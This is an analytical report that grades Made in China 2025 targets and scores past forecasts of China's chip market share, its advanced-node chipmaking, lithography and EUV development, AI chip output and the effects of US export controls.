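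They also graded the Green Book's targets for production in China separately from its targets for Chinese companies' market share. Of nine production targets, which include output from foreign-owned factories, they found four fully achieved, two partly achieved and one not achieved at all, and left two ungraded. Chinese companies did worse on the targets for their own market share, missing those for machine tools, airliners, offshore equipment, ship equipment and energy-saving cars. One executive told them that companies had been "quietly told" that production in China could count towards the national targets. Counting foreign companies' production in China gives a higher success rate than counting only Chinese companies' output.

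| Grader | Date | What the grader counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post | April 2024 | Over 260 goals, many of them about being able to make something | Over 86% achieved |
| Bloomberg | 2024 | 13 technologies, compared with the rest of the world | Leads in 5, competitive in 7, short in 1 |
| Senator Rubio's office | 2024 | Competitiveness of the ten sectors | Leadership or substantial progress in 9 |
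| EU Chamber | 2025 | Leadership and reliance on foreign suppliers in ten sectors | Leadership in 3 |
| The Wire China | 2025 | Overall judgement on ten sectors | 6 successes, 2 failures, 2 undecided |
| Boullenois and colleagues | May 2025 | Ten sectors on four outcomes | 2 sectors strong on all four |
| Marina Zhang | June 2025 | The original targets, without a published list | 60 to 70% met |
| Blaugher and colleagues | November 2025 | 40 selected targets | 14 met, 19 missed, 5 mixed, 2 unclear |

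### Gradings from 2026

All of these evaluations predate the end of 2025, and some of the Commission's figures date from 2022 or 2023. Later evaluations could have overturned some of the Commission's results, but so far they have changed little. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in *From assembly line to advanced manufacturing* (2026), finds substantial progress but not full self-sufficiency. It estimates that domestic chip production meets about 20% of China's needs, so China clearly missed the chip target. It also reports that domestic robot makers now hold a majority of the home market, but the target was 70%.

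The evaluation in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, also from 2026, is far more favourable, with 15 of 16 sub-industries at least "basically" completing their task. That verdict covers whole sub-industries, and "basically" leaves room for missed percentage targets, so it doesn't contradict any individual result in the Commission's tables. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (2026) is mainly about how the policy is evolving, so neither source changes the count of 14 out of 40.

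Most of the misses are too large for another year's data to reverse. Chinese firms had about a third of the machine tool market against a target of 80%, and local suppliers provided about a quarter of medical imaging equipment against a target of 70%. The closest miss was the share of airliners, at 7% against a target of 10%.

### Which grade suits a forecaster

A forecaster should start from the Commission's count. Blaugher and colleagues judged China against the 2015 text, usually against a stated number and year, and published the outcome beside each target so that others can check it. The 86% figure is less suitable for predictions with a deadline because it includes goals that China reached late. The four outcomes used by Boullenois and colleagues are better for describing where an industry stands, and anyone could apply the same thresholds again in 2030. But Boullenois and colleagues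 chose those thresholds in 2025, so a forecast from 2015 cannot be scored against them.

The 35% average is too coarse to use alone, because the success rate differs by type of target. A prediction that Chinese firms will supply 70% of some market by a given year is most like the 23 share targets, of which China met two. One of those two was for renewable energy equipment, and Chinese wind turbine makers had passed that level before the planners set it. A prediction that China will build or launch something by a given date is most like the other 17 targets, of which China met 12. Without the space targets, it still met 8 of 12. But several of those eight were undemanding, such as having a handful of internationally recognised brands, so the rate for demanding engineering projects with a fixed date is probably lower.

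## How close did analysts come on China's share of its own chip market?

Chips are the easiest industry in which to check outside forecasts, because IC Insights, an American market research firm, forecast China's share of its own chip market at least six times between 2013 and 2022. The first forecast appeared in *China's IC Market Growth Continues to Outpace Its IC Manufacturing* (2013). The firm calculated the share by dividing the estimated value of chips made in China, including those from foreign-owned factories, by the value of chips bought there. TechInsights, a Canadian company, later absorbed IC Insights and continued the estimates. The latest, from TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), works out at 18.4% for 2025.

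A 2021 forecast put China's share of its own chip market at 19.4% in 2025. The commonly quoted goal of 70% for that year would be 52 points too high, but the State Council never set that goal for chips.

### One share, forecast six times

In January 2013, IC Insights expected China's share of its own chip market to rise from 11.2% in 2012 to 13.1% in 2017. Six months later, the firm's *Foreign IC Companies to Represent 70% of China's IC Production in 2017* (2013) raised the forecast to 14.4%. Both forecasts were probably too low, since the firm's later releases put the share at 15.1% in 2014 and 15.3% in 2018, which suggests about 15% in 2017. The share had already passed both forecasts in 2014, when Samsung opened a large memory chip factory in Xi'an that the forecasters knew was coming. They also expected foreign companies to make at least 70% of China's chips by 2017, which was probably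 too high, since those companies made 61% in 2019.

From 2019 the forecasts were too high instead. IC Insights forecast a share of 20.5% for 2023 in *China IC Production Forecast to Show a Strong 15% 2018-2023 CAGR* (February 2019), 20.7% for 2024 in *China to Fall Far Short of its "Made-in-China 2025" Goal* (2020), and 19.4% for 2025 in *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025" Goals* (January 2021). The last of the six forecasts, 21.2% for 2026, is in IC Insights' *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026* (2022).

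| Forecast made | Share at the time | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 11.2% (2012) | 13.1% in 2017 | About 15%, interpolated | About −2 |
| July 2013 | 11.1% (2012) | 14.4% in 2017 | About 15%, interpolated | About −1 |
| February 2019 | 15.3% (2018) | 20.5% in 2023 | About 17.5%, interpolated | About +3 |
| Early 2020 | 15.7% (2019) | 20.7% in 2024 | About 18%, interpolated | About +3 |
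| January 2021 | 15.9% (2020) | 19.4% in 2025 | 18.4% | +1 |
| May 2022 | 16.7% (2021) | 21.2% in 2026 | Not yet known | |

The interpolated outcomes lie on a straight line between published years. If the share did move that way, the firm overestimated the share's annual growth each time from 2019 on, expecting a gain of 0.7 to 1 point a year when the actual gain was about 0.4.

How good the record looks depends on the naive forecast used for comparison. For 2025, the firm's forecast was more accurate than assuming no change from 15.9%, which would have been 2.5 points too low. Extending the trend from 2010, when the share was 10.2%, gives 18.7%, which is more accurate than the firm's forecast. Extending the much flatter trend from 2014 gives 16.6%, which is less accurate. For 2023 and 2024, assuming no change would have been slightly more accurate than the published forecasts.

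The 2026 forecast looks likely to miss by more. It put production at $58.2 billion, which would require output to grow 73% in one year. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2026* (2026) projected that world chip sales would rise 27% in 2026, and Chinese output growing at that rate would reach about $43 billion.

### The right share of the wrong market

Of the six forecasts, only the one from 2021 has a published outcome for the year it predicted. IC Insights expected factories in China to make $43.2 billion of chips in 2025, or 19.4% of the Chinese market, which implies a market of about $223 billion. Both amounts are well above TechInsights' current estimates.

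| | 2020 | Forecast for 2025 | Estimate for 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | $22.7bn | $43.2bn | $33.6bn | 29% too high |
| Chinese market | $143.4bn | About $223bn | $183.0bn | 22% too high |
| Production as share of Chinese market | 15.9% | 19.4% | 18.4% | 1 point too high |
| World market | $395.7bn | $577.9bn | About $740bn | 22% too low |
| Production as share of world market | 5.7% | 7.5% | About 4.5% | 3 points too high |

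The errors in forecasting production and market size were similar in size and in the same direction, so they nearly cancelled out in the share. This was partly because a slump or boom in chip prices tends to affect production and purchases together. Between 2018 and 2019, the Chinese market shrank from $155 billion to $125 billion and production fell from $23.8 billion to $19.5 billion, yet the share moved by only 0.4 percentage points. A ratio that changes this slowly is easy to forecast. Production is harder to forecast. It grew by $10.9 billion over the forecast period, against a forecast of $20.5 billion, which is a progress ratio of 0.53.

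The forecast's worst error is in the bottom row. The firm expected China's share of world chip production by value to rise, but it has fallen since 2020. The 2025 world market figure is approximate because it is worked back from the 27% growth that TechInsights expected for 2026, but no plausible correction would turn 4.5% into 7.5%. The share probably fell partly because the recent boom has been in expensive AI chips, many of which export controls keep out of China.

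### Was it 23% in 2023?

Press reports in 2024 quoted TechInsights figures that do not fit the others, putting China's share at about 23% in 2023 and forecasting about 27% for 2027. If 23% is right, the 2019 forecast of 20.5% was 2.5 points too low rather than 3 points too high, and China's share must have fallen by almost five points in the two years to 2025, while Chinese companies were building factories.

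China's share could have jumped to 23% in 2023. Output of $33.6 billion, the 2025 figure, would have been 23% of a $146 billion market, and the market may have shrunk to about that size, since it had dropped by a fifth in 2019. But production would have had to hold up, and in 2019 it fell almost as fast as the market.

The other possibility is that TechInsights changed its method or revised its data, and it has certainly restated some figures. In January 2021 IC Insights put the Chinese market at 36% of the world's for 2020, and TechInsights now puts it at 34% for the same year. The description of production still covers Chinese companies and foreign companies with factories in China. Only summaries of the data are public, so a careful scorer has to report both figures. The one-point error for 2025 holds only if the two firms measured the same thing. Reaching 27% in 2027 would be a modest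 gain from 23%, but a rise of more than eight points in two years from 18.4%.

### Where the 70% chip goal came from

IC Insights wrote in 2019 that Made in China 2025 aimed for 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, and contrasted its own forecasts with that goal. But the State Council's figures covered components and materials in general.

CSIS described the figures correctly in 2015. That year, *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan* from USITO, the American technology industry's office in Beijing, gave aerospace, communications, railway equipment and domestic appliances as examples. By 2019, people were treating the figures as a goal for chips.

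Chinese speakers also applied the 70% goal to chips. Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and deputy chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, called it out of reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable*. The goal for components may have become a goal for chips because chips are the component people worry about most. The South China Morning Post reported that Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, promised that China would make 40% of its key components by 2020 and 75% by 2025, and complained in the same remarks about the $320 billion China had spent on imported chips in 2018. More recently, thirteen company executives set a goal of 80% for chips by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026).

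The Green Book projected a share of 41% in 2015, 49% in 2020 and 75% in 2030. It gave no figure for 2025, but steady growth between its 2020 and 2030 figures implies about 61%. Market researchers put the share at 15.9% in 2020 and 18.4% in 2025, so the projections were 33 and 42 points too high. Most of that gap was there from the start, because the Green Book began at 41% when IC Insights had measured 15.1% a year earlier. Comparing the gains is fairer. The projections implied a gain of about 20 points between 2015 and 2025, while the market researchers' series rose by about 3.

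### Kim and VerWey's critique

In 2017 the planners revised their chip figures, putting the starting share at 33% for 2016 and raising the 2020 figure from 49% to 58% and the 2030 figure from 75% to 80%. They were now calling for a gain of 25 points in four years, compared with 8 points in five years in the 2015 edition.

Two staff members of the US International Trade Commission took this version apart. Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap*, asked what would have to be true for the numbers to add up, and found several assumptions that were hard to believe:

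- **China exports no chips.** The planners counted all $65.3 billion of 2016 output as meeting home demand. Yet China exported $43 billion of memory chips in 2018, almost all from foreign-owned factories.
- **Foreign factories count as Chinese.** China could therefore reach 80% with foreign companies making most of the chips, which would defeat much of the purpose of the plan.
- **Chips in exported goods count as Chinese demand.** This put China at 54% of the world market in 2016. By two other methods, Kim and VerWey estimated that only about 20% of the world's chips ended up in products for Chinese users.
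- **Nobody reacts.** Foreign chipmakers lose market share without a fight, and the market grows smoothly although chip sales are known for booms and slumps.

If all of it came true, China would make 57% of the world's chips in 2030. Kim and VerWey called that "wildly optimistic". They offered no forecast of their own, but their doubts were well founded, since China's share of its own market in 2020 was 15.9% rather than 58%. Their paper's figure of about 23% for 2023 is the market researchers' 2019 forecast, not an outcome, and that forecast was 20.5% in the release.

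Two of their objections also apply to the 18.4% figure. It includes the output of foreign-owned factories in China and doesn't subtract exports, so the share of Chinese demand supplied by factories in China must be lower.

### Why some counts reach 30%, and others 6%

Estimates near 30% also circulate for 2025, and a few changes in definition are enough to produce such a figure from the same factories' output. Many Chinese chipmakers are foundries, which make chips to order for design companies that resell them at a higher price. IC Insights estimated that valuing these chips at the resale price would raise China's share of the world market in 2025 by a third, from 7.5% to about 10%. If only chips in products for Chinese users are counted, using the 20% estimate from 2017, China's 2025 market shrinks from $183 billion to about $148 billion.

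| Way of counting 2025 production | Share |
|---|---|
| Factory sales ÷ all chips bought in China | 18.4% |
| Factory sales ÷ chips for Chinese users only | About 23% |
| Resale value ÷ all chips bought in China | About 24% |
| Resale value ÷ chips for Chinese users only | About 30% |

These estimates are rough, because the 20% figure is old and the size of the markup is a guess. But they cover most of the range without assuming that anyone develops a new chip.

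Wei's count is higher still. He put the domestic share at 13% in 2013, close to the market researchers' 12.6%, but at 41.4% in 2022, compared with their 16.7% for 2021. He may be counting chips that Chinese companies design, wherever they are made. SEMI (2018), the trade association for chip equipment and materials makers, put the revenue of China's chip designers at $31.9 billion in 2017, more than the $23.8 billion of chips that IC Insights counted from all the factories in China in 2018. The Green Book's 41% probably came from adding the revenue of designers, factories and packaging firms, which counts part of a chip's value more than once.

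Excluding foreign-owned factories lowers China's share. In 2020 Chinese companies made $8.3 billion of the $22.7 billion of chips produced in China, and SK Hynix, Samsung, TSMC, Intel and others made the rest. Chinese companies therefore had 5.9% of their home market, compared with 6.1% in 2019 and 6.6% in 2021. IC Insights expected foreign companies to still make more than half of the chips produced in China in 2025. If they did, the Chinese-owned share of the market was below 9.2%. The Chinese-owned share is the relevant figure under a strict definition of indigenization, but few people quote it. The Taipei Representative Office in Singapore (2023) warns that published figures for China's production capacity combine Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories.

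*China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, Tiffert's chapter in a Hoover Institution book, mistakenly lists 7.5% as the forecast share for Chinese-owned firms in 2025. That figure was the forecast for all chips made in China, including those from foreign-owned factories, as a share of the world market.

### Factory capacity and expert opinion

SEMI forecast a different measure, China's share of the world's chip factory capacity. In September 2018 it expected that share to rise from 16% that year to 20% by the end of 2020. Tiffert puts it at about a quarter a few years later, again including foreign-owned factories, so the forecast was probably about right and perhaps a little low.

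eeNews Europe, an electronics news site, set that 20% beside the market researchers' forecast that factories in China would make 8.2% of the world's chips by value in 2023. Both could be true. Capacity counts silicon wafers, and a wafer of old-fashioned chips sells for far less than a wafer of the latest ones. Nearly all of China's capacity is for older types. Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider*, a TechInsights newsletter, describes a glut of such chips in China and a collapse in their prices. More factories therefore brought in less money than their number would suggest, which may be why the forecasts of production value ran too high when the capacity forecast did not.

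People in the industry were much more hopeful than the market researchers. In April 2021, three months after the forecast of 19.4%, *China's semiconductor ecosystem* (Gabriel and Venturelli, 2021) presented a survey in which the consultancy Analysys Mason asked 48 chip suppliers, customers and investors how confident they were that China would be 70% self-sufficient in several kinds of chip by 2025. For 5G phone chips, 40% had high confidence, and for the advanced 7-nanometre manufacturing process, 37% did. In both cases fewer than 20% had low confidence. Respondents were most confident about memory chips.

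The consultants' own estimates were bolder. They put China's overall share at about 20% in 2020 and thought it could reach 75% in memory within one to three years, in 5G phone chips within two or three, and in advanced cloud processors within three or four. All these dates have passed. There are no comparable figures for each type of chip, but the national total rules out at least the memory estimate if China buys a similar mix of chips to the rest of the world. Memory made up about 28% of world chip sales in 2019, so meeting 75% of China's memory needs would alone have put the national share at 21%. The actual share for all chips reached only 18.4%, including output from foreign factories in China.

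Huawei commissioned the study while under American restrictions, when it had an interest in showing that China could manage without foreign chips. Gabriel and Venturelli end by calling for renewed international cooperation. Many of the 48 respondents also sold or bought Chinese chips for a living, so they needed the industry to succeed, though they may have believed what they said.

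## Did anyone foresee China's progress in advanced chips and chipmaking machines?

Few people did, and most of those who came close were right about the chips or the machines, but not both. Chinese firms made advanced chips sooner than many Western observers expected, but on foreign machines. The domestic machines came years later than Chinese planners wanted. China's 18.4% share of its own chip market is a poor measure of progress in either, because most of that output is older types of chip.

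Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing a process node and label it in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means more transistors per square millimetre, although it no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. Lithography uses light to print circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nm, and the most advanced, immersion machines, shine the light through water to print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A factory without EUV can reach 7 nm by multipatterning, which builds up one layer of the chip in several passes. Each pass adds cost and defects, and defects lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

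The United States built up its export controls in stages. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), Washington began pressing the Dutch in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine there. In 2019 the US barred American firms from supplying Huawei, the telecoms and phone company, without a licence. In 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The broadest rules came on 7 October 2022. The consultant Paul Triolo explains in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024) that they required licences for machines and American staff at Chinese factories making advanced memory or processors at 16/14 nm or better. They also restricted sales of the best AI chips. A 2023 update extended the controls to some older ASML immersion machines and to AI chips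 that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the 2022 rules. More rules on memory and on Huawei's suppliers followed in late 2024.

### From 14 nm to 7 nm

Chinese planners were right about 14 nm. In 2014 the State Council called for volume production at 16/14 nm by 2020, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, began making 14 nm chips in late 2019 using foreign machines. Triolo wrote in early 2024 that SMIC seemed to want a 14 nm line with only domestic machines by the end of that year. In *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), he reported that SMIC was still testing the domestic lithography machine such a line would need.

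The best-remembered case is the 7 nm processor found in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in September 2023, which SMIC had made with DUV machines. Triolo writes that one goal of the 2022 controls had been to keep Chinese firms from the transistor design that chipmakers use at 16/14 nm and below. SMIC already used that design, and reports that it could print some layers at 7 nm had worried the Pentagon in the summer of 2022, before the controls came out.

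Weeks after the phone appeared, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress that there was no evidence China could make 7 nm chips at scale. She was describing the evidence, so it would be unfair to score her remark as a forecast, but anyone who read it as one was wrong within about two years. Triolo thinks SMIC's first advanced factory probably reached its full capacity of 35,000 wafers a month in 2025, and that SMIC has enough ASML machines to equip a second factory of the same size.

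Accounts differ on how surprising the phone was. That autumn, the historian Chris Miller said people in the industry had seen it coming but some in Washington had not, according to the news site Domino Theory. Blaugher and colleagues write that the speed and relative success of SMIC's work surprised many industry experts. Both may be right, because the method was known but outsiders could not see how many working chips SMIC got from each wafer. TSMC had used similar machines for some critical layers at 7 nm before it had EUV.

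Comparing SMIC with TSMC gives a simple benchmark for all these judgements.

| SMIC process | First SMIC chips | Comparable TSMC process | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | Late 2019 | 16 nm, 2015 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2022–23 | 7 nm, 2018 | 4 to 5 years |
| Improved 7 nm (N+3) | Late 2025 | 6 nm, 2020 | About 5 years |
| 5 nm | None confirmed by mid-2026 | 5 nm, 2020 | At least 6 years |

Miller put the lag at about five years in 2023. In January 2024 Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said the gap was ten years and would last. Miller's estimate has held up better so far. A forecaster who simply assumed that SMIC would keep trailing TSMC by four or five years would have predicted both the 2023 chip and the 2025 one. That assumption stops working at 5 nm, where TSMC relied heavily on EUV machines that SMIC cannot buy.

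In December 2025 the trade press reported that SMIC had reached volume production of "5 nm-class" chips with a process called N+3. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, then took apart a Huawei phone containing the Kirin 9030, a processor made with N+3. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) describes N+3 as SMIC's third 7 nm-class process. Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the teardown, gives N+3 a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's 6 nm process. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) puts N+3's density 38% behind that of Intel's newest process. One set of N+3's wires is closer together than Intel's, but Huxiu notes that Intel deliberately spaced its wires out to make its chips easier to manufacture.

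SMIC's chips compare better on density than on power efficiency. Huxiu reports that the Kirin's largest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while the small, low-power core in Apple's chips does 20% more work on 1 watt. Some of that gap comes from chip design, but Huxiu attributes much of it to the lack of EUV. Lee (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*. On density, SemiAnalysis found that SMIC had overtaken TSMC's 6 nm process. Triolo distrusts SemiAnalysis, which he says has a stake in showing that the controls work. If so, this finding is more credible because it goes against that interest.

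The research firm IDC estimated in 2023 that China made about 1% of the world's advanced chips, and it expected only a fractional rise by 2027. SEMI counted about 850,000 wafers a month of capacity at 7 nm and below worldwide in 2024. SMIC's 35,000 wafers would be about 4% of that, and 70,000 about 8%. World capacity has grown since, and SMIC gets fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC does, but halving 4% to allow for both still gives 2%, twice IDC's 2023 estimate. So IDC's forecast was probably too low, but this conclusion relies on Triolo's estimates of SMIC's capacity, which come from unnamed industry contacts and an online commentator because SMIC doesn't publish its own.

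### Chipmaking machines

In 2015 executives of a large technology firm in the Netherlands asked Dan Hutcheson, who then ran the market research firm VLSI Research, whether Chinese competitors could challenge their equipment business by 2020 or 2025. In *Can China build an indigenous Supply Chain?*, he recalls answering that it was possible, but not in the foreseeable future. He based this on a few precedents. Taiwan and South Korea had become leaders in making chips, but Taiwan had never tried to make the machines, and South Korea had tried and fallen well short of the leading edge. Only Japan had succeeded at both, in the 1970s, when small firms could still enter the business.

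He was right about 2020, but whether he was right about 2025 depends on the machine. The Chinese firms AMEC and Naura now compete seriously in etching, which carves the printed pattern into the wafer, and in deposition, which lays down thin films. According to *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026), TSMC has begun validating AMEC's etching machines for 5 nm chips. In lithography, ASML had no Chinese rival in 2025. Hutcheson said in 2023 that Chinese firms were "decades behind" there. That was about right as a description, since ASML has sold immersion machines for roughly twenty years and China began producing its own only in 2026, but it would have been far too pessimistic as a forecast of how long the next step would take.

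The planners, by contrast, were too optimistic. The Green Book called for Chinese firms to supply half of the home market for chipmaking equipment by 2020. Blaugher and colleagues put the share at 16% in the third quarter of 2024, still 34 percentage points short almost four years after the deadline. For machines that make 20–14 nm chips, the Chinese share was 9.6% in 2023.

China's own industry association gives a much higher figure, 35% for 2025, up ten points in a year. That implies 25% for 2024, compared with the 16% that Blaugher and colleagues report. Part of the difference may come from what each source counts. The association's figure, as van Gerven reports it, covers equipment "domestically produced", which could include machines from foreign-owned factories in China. A share by number of machines would also be higher than a share by value if Chinese firms sell mostly the cheaper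 kinds. The association also represents the industry whose progress it is measuring. Even 35% in 2025 would be 15 points below the target for 2020.

The association's breakdown by type of machine is more useful than its total. Domestic suppliers had over 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measuring and inspection, and 18% in lithography. The lithography share is surprisingly high, since SMIC was still testing the first domestic immersion machine at the time. Most of that share is probably simpler machines. Triolo notes that AMIES, which makes lithography machines for packaging finished chips, had delivered its 500th by August 2025.

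China's government has since made the old target closer to a requirement. Triolo reports that, under unwritten guidance from late 2025, chipmakers should buy at least half of the machines for new production lines from domestic suppliers, except where no suitable domestic machine exists. Officials usually reject proposals that fall short. A forecast that the share will reach 50% is therefore partly a forecast of how strictly officials will enforce the rule.

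The best-known delay is that of the domestic immersion lithography machine for 28 nm chips. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography firm, was due to finish it in late 2022. In December 2023 one of SMEE's state-owned shareholders announced on social media that the company had developed the machine, then deleted the post. Weeks later, Triolo thought the machine was probably already on a test line and expected SMIC and its partners to move to a domestic 28 nm line in 2024. The first machine reached SMIC in the summer of 2025. Triolo says the scanner under test there was made by Yuliangsheng, a newer company with links to Huawei's suppliers.

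Progress since then has been faster than he expected. In February 2026 he suggested that mass production of domestic immersion machines might come in the second half of 2027. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that production had begun by July 2026, for limited commercial use. Building a few machines for customers to try falls short of mass production, so his forecast could still turn out right.

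These machines are not wholly Chinese either. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is correct, forecasts of a machine assembled by a Chinese company came true a few years late, and forecasts of one built from Chinese parts have not yet come true.

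### EUV

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, argued against export controls in 2021, warning that they would push China to make everything itself within 15 years. In December 2024 his successor, Christophe Fouquet, said that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. Neither forecast can be scored before the mid-2030s. In April 2025 Fouquet said China would need "many, many years", which is too vague to score.

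Triolo's 2024 article contains the boldest forecast. In the most optimistic scenario he had heard from industry watchers, SMIC could begin testing a prototype EUV machine in 2025. He added that other assessments were much less optimistic, and mentioned a presentation in which the research firm Gartner predicted progress much later in the decade.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the Dutch company's machines, using parts from older ASML models and from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

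The optimistic scenario was right about the date, with two caveats. First, the evidence is thin. Reuters relied mainly on two anonymous people, and Triolo himself is wary of the report. He writes that industry observers have seen no independent proof, though he thinks it highly likely that the team has generated some EUV light. Second, his article containing the optimistic scenario also relayed optimistic dates for the 28 nm and 14 nm lines, and those proved wrong. Someone who forecasts early dates for every technology will be right about whichever one moves fastest.

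Making EUV light is also only an early step toward making chips. Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged mainly because the team could not get optics like those Zeiss makes for ASML. Triolo lists two other obstacles: light-sensitive coatings that work with EUV, and the machines that draw the master patterns, or masks. He knows of no Chinese supplier that can match the leading makers of those mask machines, one Austrian and one Japanese. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to 2019, when customers sold the first chips made with its machines. If China needed as long, it would reach that point in 2043. China will probably need less time, because its engineers know that the design works and some of them helped build it. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that it is "just a question of timeline".

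The news since then has been modest. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with a claimed 90% domestic parts. It produces 15 watts (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026), while ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. The company promises commercial use in three to five years. Korean specialists quoted in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. Jo also reports that experts doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade, which is close to what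 ASML's chiefs have said.

### AI chips and the memory they need

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The estimate is hard to check because Huawei is privately held and keeps its production figures secret. Some Ascend chips may also contain silicon that TSMC made for other customers, who passed it on to Huawei. TechInsights reported on that trade, and in October 2025 China's commerce ministry added the firm to a blacklist of foreign companies, which is likely to make independent counts scarcer.

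Triolo writes that a wafer holds about 60 Ascend chips, of which reportedly fewer than ten work. At nine working chips per wafer, 200,000 chips would take about 22,000 wafers, less than a month's output at one of SMIC's advanced factories. Some Ascend models combine two pieces of silicon, which would double the number of wafers needed. By this rough estimate, the machines could have made far more than 200,000 chips in either case. If Kessler's limit held, it was because SMIC gave most of its wafers to phone processors and other customers, or because memory ran short.

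Estimates of what is possible in 2026 vary for the same reason. Triolo cites a calculation of 3 million AI chips a year, from 100,000 wafers with 30 working chips each, and calls it an upper bound. But 30 is more than three times the reported yield, and at nine per wafer the total would be 900,000. However, 100,000 wafers is only about one month of the capacity he expects by the end of 2026, and he acknowledges the total could be much higher if SMIC used all its advanced machines for AI chips. The estimates depend heavily on the yield and the share of wafers used for AI chips, and SMIC publishes neither.

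Banks prefer to forecast market share. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs expected domestic suppliers to take more than half of China's AI chip market that year. That forecast can't be checked until the year ends, and market share is a poor guide to manufacturing. It rises when Huawei makes more chips, but also when Washington or Beijing keeps Nvidia out. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reports that China's large AI companies are buying more domestic chips under direct pressure from Beijing. Reported orders are no better evidence. In late 2025, the press reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would buy about $5.7 billion of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026, but Triolo says the story was false.

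Memory may limit AI chips more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which makers build by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of working memory, planned to start mass production of the third generation, HBM3, in 2026. In February, Triolo expected CXMT to make mostly the older HBM2 and HBM2E, with a limited start on HBM3, while Huawei relied on a stockpile from South Korean suppliers.

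China has done better in ordinary memory than he expected. In 2024 he described CXMT and YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, as "hobbled by lack of access to cutting-edge tools". YMTC had laid off thousands of workers in January 2023, soon after the controls came in. By early 2026 it had a flash production line that used only domestic machines, according to Triolo. Huxiu reports that one version of Huawei's flagship phone now contains CXMT memory, whereas the 2023 model probably relied on stockpiled memory from South Korea's SK Hynix.

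### Did the controls delay China or hurry it along?

The case that the controls delayed China is strongest for the chips themselves. Reuters' sources, who worked on or near the EUV project and had no reason to flatter Washington, said the restrictions had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. Blaugher and colleagues also think the controls probably added to the delay. The Kirin 9030 shows that making chips without EUV increases power use and complexity. Hutcheson said in 2023 that the controls were working because they kept Chinese chipmakers a couple of generations behind, down from three or four earlier.

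Some who share this view want the controls tightened. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that China can make up for weaker AI chips by using more of them because it is adding power plants quickly, and that older DUV machines let it make such chips in quantity. Even a correct forecast about process nodes may therefore miss what matters for AI.

Triolo argues the opposite, and his case is strongest for machines. Before 2022, he says, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk a production line on inferior domestic equipment when they could buy the best from abroad. The controls removed that option, and AMEC and Naura then got years of experience in real factories, which subsidies had not given them. One engineer called it the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". Another industry source told him that SMIC's advanced processes would probably have gone nowhere if Huawei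 had not lost access to TSMC and needed a new supplier.

The timing partly fits Triolo's account. China fell far short of the Green Book's 50% target for machines in the years when foreign equipment was mostly available. According to the industry association, the domestic share in lithography then rose from about 8% in 2022 to 18% in 2025. But the controls cannot explain all of that increase, because China also spent far more on chips over those years and the machines sold in 2025 took more than three years to develop. Triolo's sources are also mostly people in the industry, and American and European toolmakers lose sales because of the controls.

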